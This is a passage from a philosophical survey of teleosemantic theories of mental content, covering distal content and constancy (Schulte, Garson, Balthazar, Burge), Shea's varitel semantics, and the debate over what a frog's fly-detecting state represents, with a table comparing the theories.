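Garson agrees with Schulte that the solution depends on many different inputs leading to a single internal state. But he points out that Dretske had already used this idea in 1986, and that constancy mechanisms are only one example of it. Standard constancy mechanisms work within a single sense, so they do not produce a state like the kangaroo rat's, which occurs whether the rat sees or hears a rattlesnake. Yet Schulte thinks R represents the object because no single type of input is always present, and that reason also applies to the rat. Garson compares Schulte to someone who claims that knowledge requires justified true belief, but argues only that people can't know what is false or what they don't believe, which supports requiring true belief but not justification.

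Schulte can reply that he is explaining perception, not every state that represents something. Garson anticipates this and answers that a more general theory is better if it works equally well. This seems right about the many inputs, but it doesn't show that a single explanation will also deal with the disjunction of inputs, on which Garson and Schulte differ more sharply.

Garson thinks that requiring the least disjunctive content is an ad hoc way to exclude disjunctions. He prefers Dretske's appeal to learning new signs, and he answers the worry that R's content might change as the list of signs grows by arguing that R never represents the list. The mechanism that all members of the species share has the function of producing R in response to whatever stimuli learning recruits, rather than to a particular look, sound or smell. Because content depends on functions, R's content is not a list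 of particular stimuli even at a single moment.

Schulte has replied that this alternative faces two fundamental problems, one of which he calls the empirical problem. Whether a perceptual system can recruit new stimuli is a matter for experiment, and a system might track size or colour without being able to learn new signs of it. Toads do learn about prey to some extent. Ewert reports that toads trained to take food from a hand become less selective and respond to things they would otherwise ignore. But this doesn't show that toads can learn an open-ended series of new signs for an object's height, which Garson's solution would need to explain how they represent height.

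The other problem is that response functions can change. Because learning can confer functions, the rat's nervous system may acquire a new one whenever a new sign, such as a smell, begins to cause R and helps the rat to avoid snakes. The nervous system would then have a function for each sign, and R's content could again be a list that changes over time. Garson can insist that only the function shared by the whole species counts, but he also accepts learned functions, so he would have to explain why these don't affect content.

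In his remaining objection, about the insects, Garson accepts that R may represent red but denies that choosing between red and potassium has anything to do with the distality problem. Both are properties of the same insect, so the question is which property R represents, not which object. He is right about that pair of candidates, but Schulte's immediacy condition also helps us choose between objects. If the insects get their potassium from a certain plant, the plant is an earlier cause of R, and we still have to explain why R represents the insect instead.

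### The brightest patch

Balthazar's main objection is that constancy mechanisms do not eliminate causes at the senses, because each mechanism must work from something in the input. Suppose two surfaces fill a person's view, a white one that reflects all the light falling on it and a grey one that reflects half. The eye receives only the product of the light falling on a surface and the proportion it reflects, so the same amount of light could come from the white surface in dim light or the grey surface in light twice as strong.

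One simple mechanism treats the brightest patch in view as white and judges the other patches by comparison with it. Balthazar works through three cases:

| Lighting | Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | How A and B look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | White and middle grey |
| Dim and even | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | White and middle grey |
| Uneven | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | Greyer and white |

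In the first two cases, the person sees A as white although the light from it has halved, which is colour constancy. In the third, the mechanism fails and she has an illusion. Let R be the state that makes a surface look white. R does not always occur with the same amount of light, so Schulte's argument seems to apply. But whenever a white surface has caused R, the light from it has also been the brightest patch in view. Being the brightest patch is a property of the input, and R responds to it as reliably as to white surfaces.

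Real visual systems use more complicated clues, but Balthazar argues that leading models of colour constancy follow the same strategy of using some feature of the input that usually stays the same while the colour does. This is hard to avoid, because a visual system has access to colours only through light. If R occurs in response to white surfaces in many conditions, some pattern in the input, however complicated, must lead to R in all of them.

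Immediacy favours the brightest patch over the white surface, so Schulte has to argue that the surface's colour is more natural. He could say that being the brightest patch, unlike being white, is relational, since it depends on other patches. Balthazar first questions whether this makes it less natural. Schulte explained natural properties as ones that are not disjunctive, and a relational property need not be disjunctive. Many philosophers count distances in space and time, which are relations, among the most natural properties.

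Balthazar then argues from chemistry that the causes in the surface are relational too. Many objects are coloured because electrons just below the surface absorb some of the light. An electron can absorb a photon, the smallest unit of light, only if the photon's energy equals the gap between the electron's present energy level and a vacant higher one. In a simplified example, an object with gaps of 2.2 and 3.0 electronvolts absorbs photons of about those energies from white light and sends back the rest. An electron with an energy of 2 electronvolts absorbs visible light if the nearest vacant level is 2 electronvolts higher, but not if it is 4 electronvolts higher. The colour therefore depends on a difference between energies rather than on the electron's own energy, much as the brightest patch depends on a difference between amounts of light.

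Schulte might answer that R represents the surface's reflectance, its disposition to reflect a certain proportion of the light at each wavelength. This disposition seems to belong to the surface alone, but it can have very different physical bases. Some surfaces absorb light through their electrons, while others have tiny structures that make light waves reinforce or cancel each other. Philosophers disagree about whether such a property is natural or in effect a disjunction of its bases. Balthazar concludes that naturalness gives no clear reason to prefer the surface to the input.

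This argument is convincing for colour but weaker for size. Being 1 centimetre high seems a fairly simple property, and the chemistry of colour gives no reason to think otherwise, whereas the matching property of the toad's input combines the angle of an image with several signs of distance. Naturalness might therefore favour the object's property over the input's for size, even if it doesn't for colour.

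Neander's second clause would rule out the brightest patch as the content, because responding to the patch was a means of responding to white surfaces. But the same clause gave the insect's potassium as the content instead of its colour. Adding Schulte's immediacy condition would not solve this by itself, because the clause selects causes further from R and the condition selects nearer ones. The theory would still need to explain why content stops at the surface of the object.

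### Perception and registering information

Tyler Burge made constancy central to his account of perception in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He uses it to determine which states represent anything at all, whereas Schulte's 2018 proposal is mainly about which thing a perceptual state represents. On Burge's view, an animal perceives its surroundings when it can track the same property through changes in the stimulation of its senses. An animal whose states vary with that stimulation, without any constancy, only registers information.

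The magnetic bacteria register the local magnetic field in this sense. Biologists can explain how the bacteria swim by describing this sensitivity and its benefits. Burge objects that also calling the magnetosomes' alignment accurate or inaccurate "gains no empirical traction" (quoted in de Sá Pereira 2023, *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*). He concludes that teleosemantic theories attribute representation far too widely, since plants and single-celled organisms also have states with selected functions.

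In 2015 Schulte responded by adding Burge's constancy requirement to teleosemantics. On Schulte's account, the system that produces a sensory representation must have a constancy mechanism, which he describes without mentioning content, and other representations depend on sensory ones. Patrick Butlin thinks an animal can have representations without constancy if it has what he calls an active consumer, in which one process generates behaviour and a separate one fits it to the surroundings. Artiga instead accepts that very simple organisms have representations, and argues that Burge assumes what he needs to prove when he denies that attributing representations to them explains anything.

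Even a theory that includes constancy would not satisfy Burge, because he also thinks that accuracy is different from biological success. An animal that flees from a harmless shadow has made a mistake, but its system for avoiding predators may be working just as it should. De Sá Pereira agrees with Burge about bacteria but not about separating accuracy from success. A tiger stalking a deer has to keep track of the deer's size, colour and position while the input to its eyes changes, and it could hardly ever succeed if it usually got these wrong. He concludes that the function of the tiger's perceptual states is to track the deer accurately.

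De Sá Pereira's example shows that accuracy can be useful enough for selection to favour it, but it doesn't answer Burge's example, which is meant to show that a perception can be inaccurate without any failure of function. A teleosemantic theorist can reply that two functions are involved. The animal's visual system has failed in its function of responding to predators, although the larger system for avoiding predators has performed its function by erring on the side of caution.

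Ned Block, who agrees with Burge on most matters, doubted in 2023 that perception requires constancy. Midwife toads show why it is hard to draw the boundary of perception at constancy. About two weeks after metamorphosis, they judge the size of prey mainly by the angle it takes up in their visual field, and they judge its real size only about six months later. If size constancy were the only kind that mattered, a young toad would hunt for months before it perceived any prey. But it may have other constancies from the start, since adult common toads recognize a wormlike stripe across changes in its speed and direction. Schulte could also say that the young toad's visual system already has the function of tracking real size but cannot yet perform it, just as a damaged pineal gland has a function it cannot perform. Burge cannot give this answer, because his account depends on what the animal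 can do.

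## Content fixed by what explains success at a task

Ewert could follow a toad's prey-catching through a few classes of cells, but much of what animals do involves many brain areas that pass signals back and forth, which makes it hard to tell which mechanism produces a state and which acts on it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts instead from what the whole system achieves. He asks which connections between its internal states and the world explain this success, and he holds that those connections determine what the states represent. He calls the theory varitel semantics, and it allows for several kinds of connection and function. It doesn't cover beliefs, desires or conscious experiences, which may get their content in other ways.

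### Task functions

What a system can succeed or fail at depends on its task functions. A task function is an outcome that meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances that could affect success.
2. Producing it in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now, because natural selection favoured it, feedback reinforced it or it helped to keep the organism alive. Alternatively, someone designed the system to produce it.

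Since designed functions depend on somebody's intentions, Shea concentrates on the other sources.

Reaching for an object meets both conditions. If experimenters secretly move a target while a person's eyes are moving, her hand changes course and still reaches the target. If she puts on goggles that shift her view by 15 degrees, she misses at first but learns over repeated attempts to hit the target again. By contrast, a ball that shook constantly would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but it would have no task function, because its movement would not depend on anything it detected.

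To show why history matters, Shea imagines two monkeys that come into being by chance, like Swampman. One grasps the grapes it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, nothing makes one right and the other wrong. But once the first monkey has eaten some grapes, grasping them has helped keep it alive, so its reaching can now succeed or fail.

The two conditions tend to occur together in nature. Selection and learning favour more dependable ways of getting a useful result, and one such way is to compute with internal states that correspond to things in the world. Shea argues that this combination makes it useful to explain behaviour in terms of representations.

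### Connections that a system can exploit

An internal state R carries exploitable information about a condition S if, for a single underlying reason, P(S given R) is higher than P(S) throughout some region, or lower throughout it. The requirement of a single reason excludes lucky guesses. Suppose a certain shade of green indicates a harmful bacterium on meat and, for an unrelated reason, a plant toxin on leaves. Someone who had learned to avoid green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right only by accident.

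A system can also exploit a structural correspondence, in which a relation between internal states matches a relation between things in the world, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Such correspondences are easy to find. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards are higher up than snakes, so some relation between the vervets' three alarm calls matches this order. But the monkeys don't respond to any such relation between the calls, so they learn nothing about height from them. Shea therefore counts a correspondence as exploitable only if the system's processing is sensitive to the relation between its internal states, and the matching relation in the world matters to its task.

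### What counts as a direct explanation

Any internal state correlates with many conditions. On Shea's account, a state R represents a condition S if R's correlation with S directly explains how the system performs its task functions. Shea calls such an explanation "unmediated". The explanation is indirect if it also depends on a correlation between S and something else. For example, the frog's state correlates with small dark things, but this explains how frogs get fed only if we add that small dark things are often food. The state's correlation with flying food explains it without that addition, so "small dark thing" is not the state's content.

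The explanation has to cover how the outcome became established or how the system achieves it in varied circumstances, and it has to fit the system's internal processing. Since different parts of the system usually do different jobs, the best explanation will usually connect those parts with different conditions.

Shea suggests a rough way to check a proposed content, which is to imagine making each of R's correlations more or less reliable. The correlation whose reliability most affects the system's chances of success probably gives R's content.

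### How a rat finds its way back to food

One of Shea's main examples is the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain that contains place cells. Each of these cells fires when the rat is in a particular place. When the rat is resting or about to set off, the cells also fire in sequences that match routes it has taken or is about to take, because cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other. Shea supposes that the rat runs through several sequences leading to a place where it has found food, and then follows the one that takes the least time.

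The rat's task function is to reach the food. It can do this from many starting points and by many routes, and earlier rewards reinforced the behaviour. Suppose that one cell's firing, R, occurs when the rat is at a place L, and that the rat then sets off in the right direction. Shea, in a reply to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, compares three conditions that might correlate with R:

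| Candidate content | Role in explaining the rat's success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The rat is at L | Direct: going that way from L leads to the food | Kept |
| There is a little black dot on the floor here | Indirect: the dot matters only because it is a sign of L | Dropped |
| The visible features here are at certain angles to each other | Indirect: the angles matter only because they are a sign of L | Dropped |

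If the rat recognizes L by the visible features, R could correlate more strongly with those features than with L. This doesn't affect the result of the test, which concerns what causes the behaviour to succeed, not what causes R.

The relation between place cells also has content. When one cell activates another, this represents that the two places are close together. Even if the timing of the cells' activity happened to match differences in brightness between places better than it matched distances, the relation would still not represent brightness. A short route gets the rat to its food efficiently because it is short, and brightness could help to explain this only by correlating with distance. The correspondence between the cells' relations and distances can also give content to a new cell, which could represent a place because of its connections with other cells, even before its firing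 correlated with the rat's being there.

The test does not settle whether the cells represent absolute positions or positions relative to landmarks, and Shea accepts that their content is indeterminate to that extent. The example depends on whether rats use these sequences to choose their routes. In a second reply to reviewers, Shea (2021) agrees with the neuroscientist John Krakauer that the evidence is not yet conclusive.

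### Why a weak correlation is enough

Purely statistical theories tend to favour causes close to R because they fix content by the strongest connection. Shea's definition requires only that R raise the probability of S, so in the earlier example the dog and its look are both candidates. If R makes an animal run away, and running away helped in the past because it took the animal away from dogs, then R represents the dog. Weak correlations can also be worth exploiting. The beavers' splash is usually a false alarm, but its correlation with predators is enough to explain why diving was worthwhile.

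The psychologist Randy Gallistel thinks this notion of correlation is too weak and suggests using mutual information instead. Shea replies that a stronger measure would not identify R's content either. Mutual information is usually measured between a whole set of internal states and a whole set of conditions, so it doesn't show which condition a particular state represents. Even when it is applied to single states, many candidates remain. In Shea's theory, which of them is the content depends on the processing and the task.

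Shea also says that his definition does not depend on what happens when R is absent. That seems wrong, because R can raise the probability of S only if S is less probable without R. This matters little, since the relevant probabilities are those in the circumstances where the behaviour became established.

S doesn't have to cause R. If patches of light on the ground triggered R, and prey usually landed there a moment later, R could represent the prey. The theory therefore avoids Ganson's objection that distance does not cause some of the cues animals use to judge it. But it also leads to Millikan's conclusion about the kimu. If they are as simple as the systems Shea discusses, their internal state represents the snorf-free direction, even though no snorf affects that state.

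### Doing without a single producer and consumer

In an experiment by Mante and colleagues that Shea discusses, monkeys watched an array of moving red and green dots. On each trial, a symbol on the screen showed whether they would be rewarded for responding to the more common colour or to the main direction of movement. They responded by looking at one of two circles. A network of neurons in the prefrontal cortex registered both colour and movement, and the symbol determined which one affected the choice.

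The monkeys' task function was to get juice. On Shea's account, one component represents whether colour or movement will bring a reward. The network represents whether most dots are red or green, and also whether they are mainly moving left or right. He considers several alternatives:

- **States of the senses.** The components also correlate with activity in earlier visual areas, but that activity helps to explain the rewards only because it correlates with the dots and the symbol.
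- **One combined content.** One could treat all the components as a single input to the mechanism that moves the eyes, with a content like "looking left will bring juice". This leaves out how the monkey works out where to look.
- **Only the relevant feature.** The network might represent colour on colour trials and movement on movement trials. But this overlooks the fact that the neural activity for movement, which has little effect on a colour trial, would drive the choice if the symbol were different.

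The combined content would suit a theory that treats the eye-movement mechanism as the consumer. For Shea, no single mechanism has that special role, and each component gets its content from its part in the whole process.

A signal may also go to two mechanisms that use it differently. When the worm *C. elegans* moves forward, the signal that drives the movement also cancels a balancing reflex that would get in the way. The signal is both an instruction to the worm to move and, for the mechanism behind the reflex, information that the worm is about to move. Other circuits contain feedback loops, in which a component acts on the results of its own earlier activity.

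A defender of consumer-based theories could reply, as Papineau might, that any mechanism that responds to a state can be its consumer. This works well enough for the worm, but in a network where many areas affect each other, it requires finding a separate function for each area's response. It is often easier to say what the whole animal is trying to achieve.

### Healthy flies

Neander said that Millikan's theory implies that the frog's state means "uninfected food", and Shea's theory might seem to imply the same because it relies on explanations of success. Shea replies that causal explanations generalize over many events and don't list every obstacle that was absent. An explanation of how frogs survived can say that they caught flies without adding that the flies were harmless and slow enough to catch. He also requires the content to figure in a lawful correlation, which counts against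 the content being a disjunction of three local species of fly. The frog's state may still be indeterminate between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", so he describes its content loosely as "something flyish".

This reply is hard to combine with the test for a direct explanation. "Small dark thing" was ruled out because catching small dark things helped frogs only when the things were food. But catching flies helped frogs only when the flies were not badly infected, so the correlation with flies also seems to explain success only through a further correlation, between flies and wholesome food. Shea could answer that a fly's nutrients cause the frog to survive and an infection merely interferes, whereas being dark contributes nothing to the frog's survival. That difference is real, but it depends on separating causes from background conditions, and Putnam argued against Fodor that people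 make this separation according to their interests.

### Is content only a gloss?

Frances Egan makes a similar objection to Shea's whole account, arguing that it yields determinate contents only by appealing to pragmatic considerations. Many objective causal relations connect a rat's brain with its surroundings, and she thinks Shea's preference for unmediated ones reflects the interests of people who want to explain the rat's behaviour.

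Shea answers that his test picks out causes, and that if the resulting explanations are easier to follow, that is only a side effect. He compares this to the way longer texts tend to be harder to explain, although a text's length depends on its number of words, not on its difficulty. In the same way, being at L helped to cause the rat's success and the black dot did not, whatever anyone wants to explain. He adds that if causal explanation does depend on people's interests, content is no worse off than the properties that other special sciences study. The reply is convincing about the dot, but less so about the flies, where the choice is between a broader and a narrower description of the same cause.

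Egan also argues that we don't strictly need content to explain behaviour, because the correlations between internal states and the world can explain it. Shea replies that correlations can help to explain how a rat gets somewhere, but not why getting there counts as a success, which depends on the history of rewards. Egan could accept this and say that the correlations and the history together explain everything. But if content consists in that combination, as Shea thinks, then anyone who uses the combination to explain behaviour is already using content, even without using the word.

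Egan develops her alternative in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). She accepts that what scientists call representations are real causes of behaviour, but regards their content as a "pragmatically motivated gloss". In her summary for the *Brains Blog*, she adds that there is no special relation between a state and what it is about, and that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. On this view, a neuroscientist who says that a place cell represents L is describing the cell's activity in a way that helps explain how rats navigate, and no further fact about the cell makes L its content.

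Egan had raised doubts about determinacy earlier, in the comments on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post by Gualtiero Piccinini. She pointed out that the natural relations these theories use connect a state with undetached parts of cows as well as with cows. Dan Ryder replied that the most natural explanation of why a system for tracking objects evolved mentions whole objects, just as we say that protons attract electrons, not that undetached parts of protons do. He thought that anyone who rejected this answer would end up doubting that there are better and worse ways of dividing up the world for any causal explanation. Ryder's reply supports Shea's reliance on causes, but it helps less with infected flies, since "fly" and "uninfected fly" are both ordinary descriptions of whole objects.

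Other critics object to Egan's own position. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call her realism about internal states and her pragmatism about their content "uneasy bedfellows". Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends the explanatory role of content and describes the gloss as a way of marketing research, governed only by pragmatic principles. Egan can reply that a gloss may also help us understand how a mechanism works. But she then needs to explain why some glosses help more than others without appealing to the connections that Shea identifies with content.

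### Success and other things to explain

Robert Rupert, whose own theory selects the most efficient cause, objects that cognitive scientists explain much more than success at tasks. He suggests that they explain departures from a null hypothesis. Shea agrees that they study many other things, but says he is asking only which behaviours count as successes that correct representation could explain.

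Many of the other cases still fit Shea's account. People with delusions represent the world wrongly, which helps explain why their lives go badly. Effects of brain damage may depend on the physical properties of internal states rather than on their content. A success doesn't have to be good, since correct representations can help someone catch a falling child or stab a person in the heart. Shea adds that a theory based only on probabilistic generalizations would still have to explain what is special about representation, because scientists in every field explain things by how they vary together.

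### Are the conditions too weak?

Krakauer's main objection is that the theory attributes representations to systems too simple to have them. He thinks a system needs something like a model that it can use independently of its current input to represent anything, as a rat may when it plans a route. Shea's conditions also apply to some systems in which internal states simply lead from input to behaviour.

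Shea replies that needing to mention representations in an explanation may be good evidence that a system has them, but it isn't what makes the system have them. Physicists need general relativity to explain a feature of Mercury's orbit but not to explain the path of a cannonball, yet the theory is true of both. Likewise, one can explain why most moths in a dark forest are dark by saying that predators eat the pale ones, without mentioning natural selection, even though natural selection is taking place.

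The conditions exclude some robust behaviour. A frog without a working brain can still wipe irritants off various parts of its body, and can use different limbs to do it. If it relies only on separate reflexes, on Shea's view it represents nothing. Experiments could in principle show whether it works that way.

Shea's comparisons show that a system could have representations that no one needs to mention. But his main argument for his theory was that content explains behaviour better than anything else would, and he admits that we may not need to appeal to content in some simple systems. He includes these systems because they have the same combination of features that makes content useful in complex ones. Krakauer can answer that the ability to use a model without current input is one of the features that make content useful.

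## When the state tracks a correlated proxy

When something small, dark and moving crosses a frog's field of view, a state R occurs in the frog's visual system and the frog shoots out its tongue. What it catches is usually a fly, which is food for frogs. Millikan, Neander and Shea agree about almost everything that happens here, but they disagree about which of these properties R represents. R responds to how the thing looks, so being small, dark and moving is a correlated proxy for being a fly and for being food.

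An experimenter could separate the properties by rolling a small metal pellet past the frog. A frog that snaps at the pellet has made a mistake if R means "fly" or "food", but not if R means "small, dark, moving thing". A dark pellet of frog food would separate "fly" from "food", because it is food but not a fly.

The argument depends partly on whether the properties always occur together where frogs live or sometimes occur separately. In either case, each property might play its own part in explaining why frogs evolved to have R.

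### Properties that always occur together

Fodor argued in 1990 that theories of selected functions cannot determine what the frog represents. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. A frog then gets the same meals whether it snaps at flies or at small, dark, moving things. Collier quotes Fodor's joke that Darwin is interested in the number of flies you eat, "but not what description you eat them under". We can say equally truly that the frog's visual system has the function of detecting flies or of detecting small, dark, moving things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if R's content depends on which description someone prefers, the theory has not explained content in natural terms.

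Millikan and Neander reply with a distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose someone pours beads into a sieve, and the only beads small enough to fall through are green. There has been selection *of* green beads, since those are the ones that end up in the tray. But there has been selection *for* smallness alone, because the beads fell through due to their size. A large green bead would have stayed in the sieve, and a small red one would have fallen through. Selection can therefore distinguish two properties even when they always occur together, as they did among these beads, and Fodor was wrong to deny this.

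Collier applies the distinction to toads. Suppose that in the past all wormlike things, and only those, were brown. Toads would have evolved the same visual circuit if their prey had been wormlike but not brown, but a different one if it had been brown but not wormlike. Selection therefore favoured a response to wormlike things rather than brown ones.

This rules out many unwanted contents for the frog's state, such as "six-legged thing", since flies with eight legs would have fed frogs just as well. But it doesn't settle which of the contents philosophers defend is right. Frogs that snapped at small, dark, moving things would have gone hungry if those things had not been food, and R would not have helped frogs catch their food if it had been large and pale. The look and the food value both made a difference, so both pass Sober's test. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga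 also denies that the distinction can solve the problem, although many philosophers have relied on it.

### Properties that sometimes separate

In a real pond, not everything small, dark and moving is food, and not all food is moving. A seed may blow past, and a fly may sit still. Such cases matter to the statistical theories, which compare how reliably different conditions produce R. In Fodor's imaginary pond all the probabilities would be equal, so these theories would not favor either candidate, but a few seeds and motionless flies are enough to favor the look over food. The same cases do not settle the matter for theories based on selection. They confirm that R follows the look of things and that frogs benefit from the food, which leaves the same two candidates.

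A third candidate is "fly or pellet". Artiga thinks it poses no special problem for theories of content. Pellets played no part in the evolution of R, so "fly or pellet" is no better a candidate than "fly or flying pig". Explaining what makes such artificial combinations less real than ordinary properties is hard, but that is a problem for philosophy in general.

### Properties that each play a part

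Neander described another source of uncertainty in 1995. Suppose that a population of antelopes evolves a different form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, for the following reasons:

changed haemoglobin → more oxygen → access to higher ground → richer summer pasture → better health → more offspring

Each step after the first is an effect of the change that benefited the antelopes and helps to explain why the change spread. There was selection for all of these effects, so the question of what the new haemoglobin is for has several correct answers. Sober's distinction doesn't help here, because none of these effects merely accompanied the ones that were selected for.

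The frog's visual system has a similar history:

response to a small, dark, moving thing → catch → nourishment → survival and offspring

The thing's appearance matters at the first step and its food value at the third. This would be true even if many small, dark, moving things were inedible and much of the frogs' food looked different, as long as frogs with R ate better than frogs without it. A theory of content therefore has to explain why one step rather than another determines what R represents.

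### What each theory implies about the frog

On Fodor's own theory, R seems to represent small, dark, moving things rather than flies. If small, dark, moving things stopped causing R, flies would stop causing it too, because they cause R only by looking that way. If flies turned white and stopped causing R, seeds and pellets would still cause it. The law about flies therefore depends on the law about small, dark, moving things, but not the reverse. Usher's and Eliasmith's theories also favour small, dark, moving things, or the light that reaches the eye, for the same reason that they favour drone flies over bees. Rupert's theory excludes small, dark, moving things because they are not a natural kind. It probably implies that R represents flies, along with any other kind of insect that causes R about as efficiently.

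Millikan bases R's content on the mechanism that darts out the tongue. Its function is to feed the frog, and it has done so when R occurred in the presence of food, so on her view R means "frog food". Neander takes R to represent the visible features, because the frog's visual system is sensitive to those and not to food value or to being a fly.

In 1993, Nicholas Agar combined the two and took R to mean "small, dark, moving frog food". Artiga objects that if every property that contributed to the frogs' success belongs in the content, R will also represent the thing as non-poisonous and good for the frog's fitness. No scientist ascribes contents like that. A theory has to give contents that are plausible as well as definite, and Neander has pointed out that it is easy to make them only definite. For example, a theory on which every mental state meant "Today is Tuesday" would give definite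 but implausible contents.

Manolo Martínez starts by asking why the properties occur together. R could not have acquired the function of indicating several properties unless something had kept them together long enough for selection to act. In the case of flies, inheritance and development keep producing things that are small, dark, winged and nourishing. Some philosophers of science define natural kinds as clusters of properties that an underlying mechanism holds together in this way. Martínez proposes that R represents the smallest such cluster that includes all the candidate properties, which for the frog is roughly a fly. He specifies the smallest because one cluster can contain another. If the whole Earth regulates itself as a single system, as the Gaia hypothesis claims, then one mechanism holds the properties of flies together with countless others. R surely does not represent the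 Earth, even so.

Artiga has two objections to this proposal. First, R also has the function of indicating the light patterns that flies produce at the frog's eye, so the smallest cluster may include those patterns and no longer be a fly. Second, the proposal works better for flies than for a property such as redness, which may not be a cluster of anything.

Artiga first uses Millikan's approach to exclude the light, because it has never fed a frog. Among the remaining properties, R represents the one that best explains why the others are present. His main example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that stay silent until a target of the right size moves in a certain direction. Suppose dragonflies ate only mosquitoes. Being a mosquito would explain why the target is small, can fly and is nourishing, but being small wouldn't explain why it can fly or is nourishing. Being a mosquito explains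 more of the other properties than any rival does, so that is what the neurons represent. By the same reasoning, the frog's state means "fly". The theory also works well for honeybees that collect water to cool their nests. Being H₂O explains why the substance is liquid, evaporates and cools the nest, and biologists do say that the bees are looking for water.

The theory works less well for animals with a varied diet. Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects, and being an aphid doesn't explain being a mosquito. Artiga concludes that the neurons represent something like "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", and that "bug" is a fair approximation in English. He finds this acceptable, but philosophers in this field have mostly tried to avoid such long disjunctions. The theory also leaves being food out of the content, although all these insects share that property and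 it explains why catching them was useful.

Other philosophers accept that R has no determinate content. Daniel Dennett sees nothing wrong with this, and Papineau accepted it in 1998, before his 2016 theory. Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's case is no worse than ordinary vagueness, and that there are good reasons to think human beliefs and desires don't share the problem. Indeterminacy would also explain why philosophers have disagreed about the frog for so long, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Artiga replies that many states in the human brain are as simple as the frog's, and that cognitive scientists do not treat their contents as indeterminate.

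An asterisk in the table marks a content inferred from the theory. The other contents come from the theory's author or from commentators. The answers about the pellets follow from the contents.

| Theory | What R represents | Is the frog wrong about a metal pellet? | Is it wrong about a pellet of food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Small, dark, moving thing* | No | No |
| Usher, Eliasmith | Small, dark, moving thing, or the light from it* | No | No |
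| Rupert | Fly, or any kind that causes R about as efficiently* | Yes | Yes |
| Dretske (1986) | Indeterminate, unless frogs can learn new signs of flies* | No definite answer | No definite answer |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes | No |
| Papineau (2016) | Food* | Yes | No |
| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | No | No |
| Schulte | Small, dark, moving thing* | No | No |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Yes | No |
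| Martínez | Fly | Yes | Yes |
| Artiga | Fly | Yes | Yes |
| Shea | "Something flyish" | Yes | No definite answer |
| Collier | Both the visible features and prey* | Right about one, wrong about the other | Right about one, wrong about the other |
| Dennett, Papineau (1998), Bergman | Indeterminate | No definite answer | No definite answer |

### Explaining vision and explaining meals

The theories in the table divide mainly over whether the state represents the look or the food, and philosophers on each side appeal to what scientists need to explain. Neander appeals to vision science, where researchers usually explain vision as a series of steps in which the brain extracts simple features and then builds more complex representations from them. On this approach, a visual system represents deeper properties, such as food value, only after it has represented surface features. Millikan's theory,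 by contrast, implies that perception in simple animals may represent only the deeper property. Collier gives the example of toads, whose prey-catching cells respond to shape and movement. A certain red earthworm tastes bad to toads and is not part of their prey, but it makes these cells fire and the toad attack. The content "wormlike", unlike "prey", fits an explanation of how the circuit produces this response.

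The argument for food starts from Price's idea that contents should make sense of behaviour. Collier gives the example of someone who looks at a barometer and picks up an umbrella because she thinks it will rain. The needle may have caused that thought, but an umbrella is an appropriate response only to rain. Similarly, a toad's snapping is appropriate only if there is something to eat. Collier thinks tracking is also necessary. If prey were always present and toads flicked out their tongues at random, the behaviour would be appropriate, but no one would say that the toads represented prey.

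Collier connects the two arguments using the vision scientist David Marr's levels of explanation. "Wormlike" belongs to the algorithmic level, where scientists explain the steps by which a system gets from input to output. "Prey" belongs to the computational level, where they explain what problem the system solves and why it works as it does. Ewert writes about both prey detection and shapes, which suggests that neuroscientists who study toads are interested in both levels.

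The umbrella example gives less support to "food" than it first appears to. The woman with the barometer has one state about the needle and another about rain, and she could have the first without the second if she didn't know what barometers were for, whereas the frog has only R. We can explain why the frog snaps by saying that R represents something small, dark and moving and that R triggers the tongue. To explain why snapping feeds it, we can add that most such things in the pond are food. This explanation has to mention food, but it can do so as a fact about the pond rather than as part of what R represents. The argument from vision has a similar weakness, because a scientist can explain how R arises by describing which stimuli excite which cells, without assuming that R represents those stimuli. Each argument shows that a property belongs in some explanation, but a further argument is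 needed to show that R represents that property.

A further argument might come from asking which of the frog's failures it is useful to count as errors. On Neander's theory, a frog with a damaged thalamus misperceives when it snaps at a hand, but an intact frog that snaps at a metal pellet does not. This suits someone studying vision, because the intact frog's eyes and brain did what they evolved to do. On Millikan's theory, both frogs are wrong, which suits someone studying how frogs feed themselves, because neither frog caught any food. Neither theory has to overlook anything the other can describe, since Millikan can still say that only one of the frogs has a faulty visual system, and Neander can still say that both failed to get food.

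This gives some support to Bergman's view. Whichever content R has, the frog is right when it catches a fly and wrong when it snaps at a hand. Only cases like the pellets remain unsettled, so a state with indeterminate content can still be definitely false. The view would be much harder to accept if it were applied to people, who can think that something is a fly without thinking that it is food. But people have separate thoughts about flies and food and can use one in reasoning without the other, while nothing in the frog's behaviour seems to require more than one state.

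### States that are always wrong

On all the theories in the table that give R a definite content, R is at least sometimes true. But a state might track one property and represent another that nothing has, and so be false every time. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, compares this to a test that is reliable but not valid. An aptitude test is reliable if the same person gets about the same score each time she takes it, but the scores might depend on her parents' income rather than her aptitude. Colour experience could be like that. A ripe tomato looks red day after day because its surface reflects light in a certain way. If nothing in the world has the simple property of redness that the tomato seems to have, the experience is reliable but always false. In this paper Mendelovici argues only that a theory of content shouldn't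 rule out the possibility that colours are unreal, not that they are unreal.

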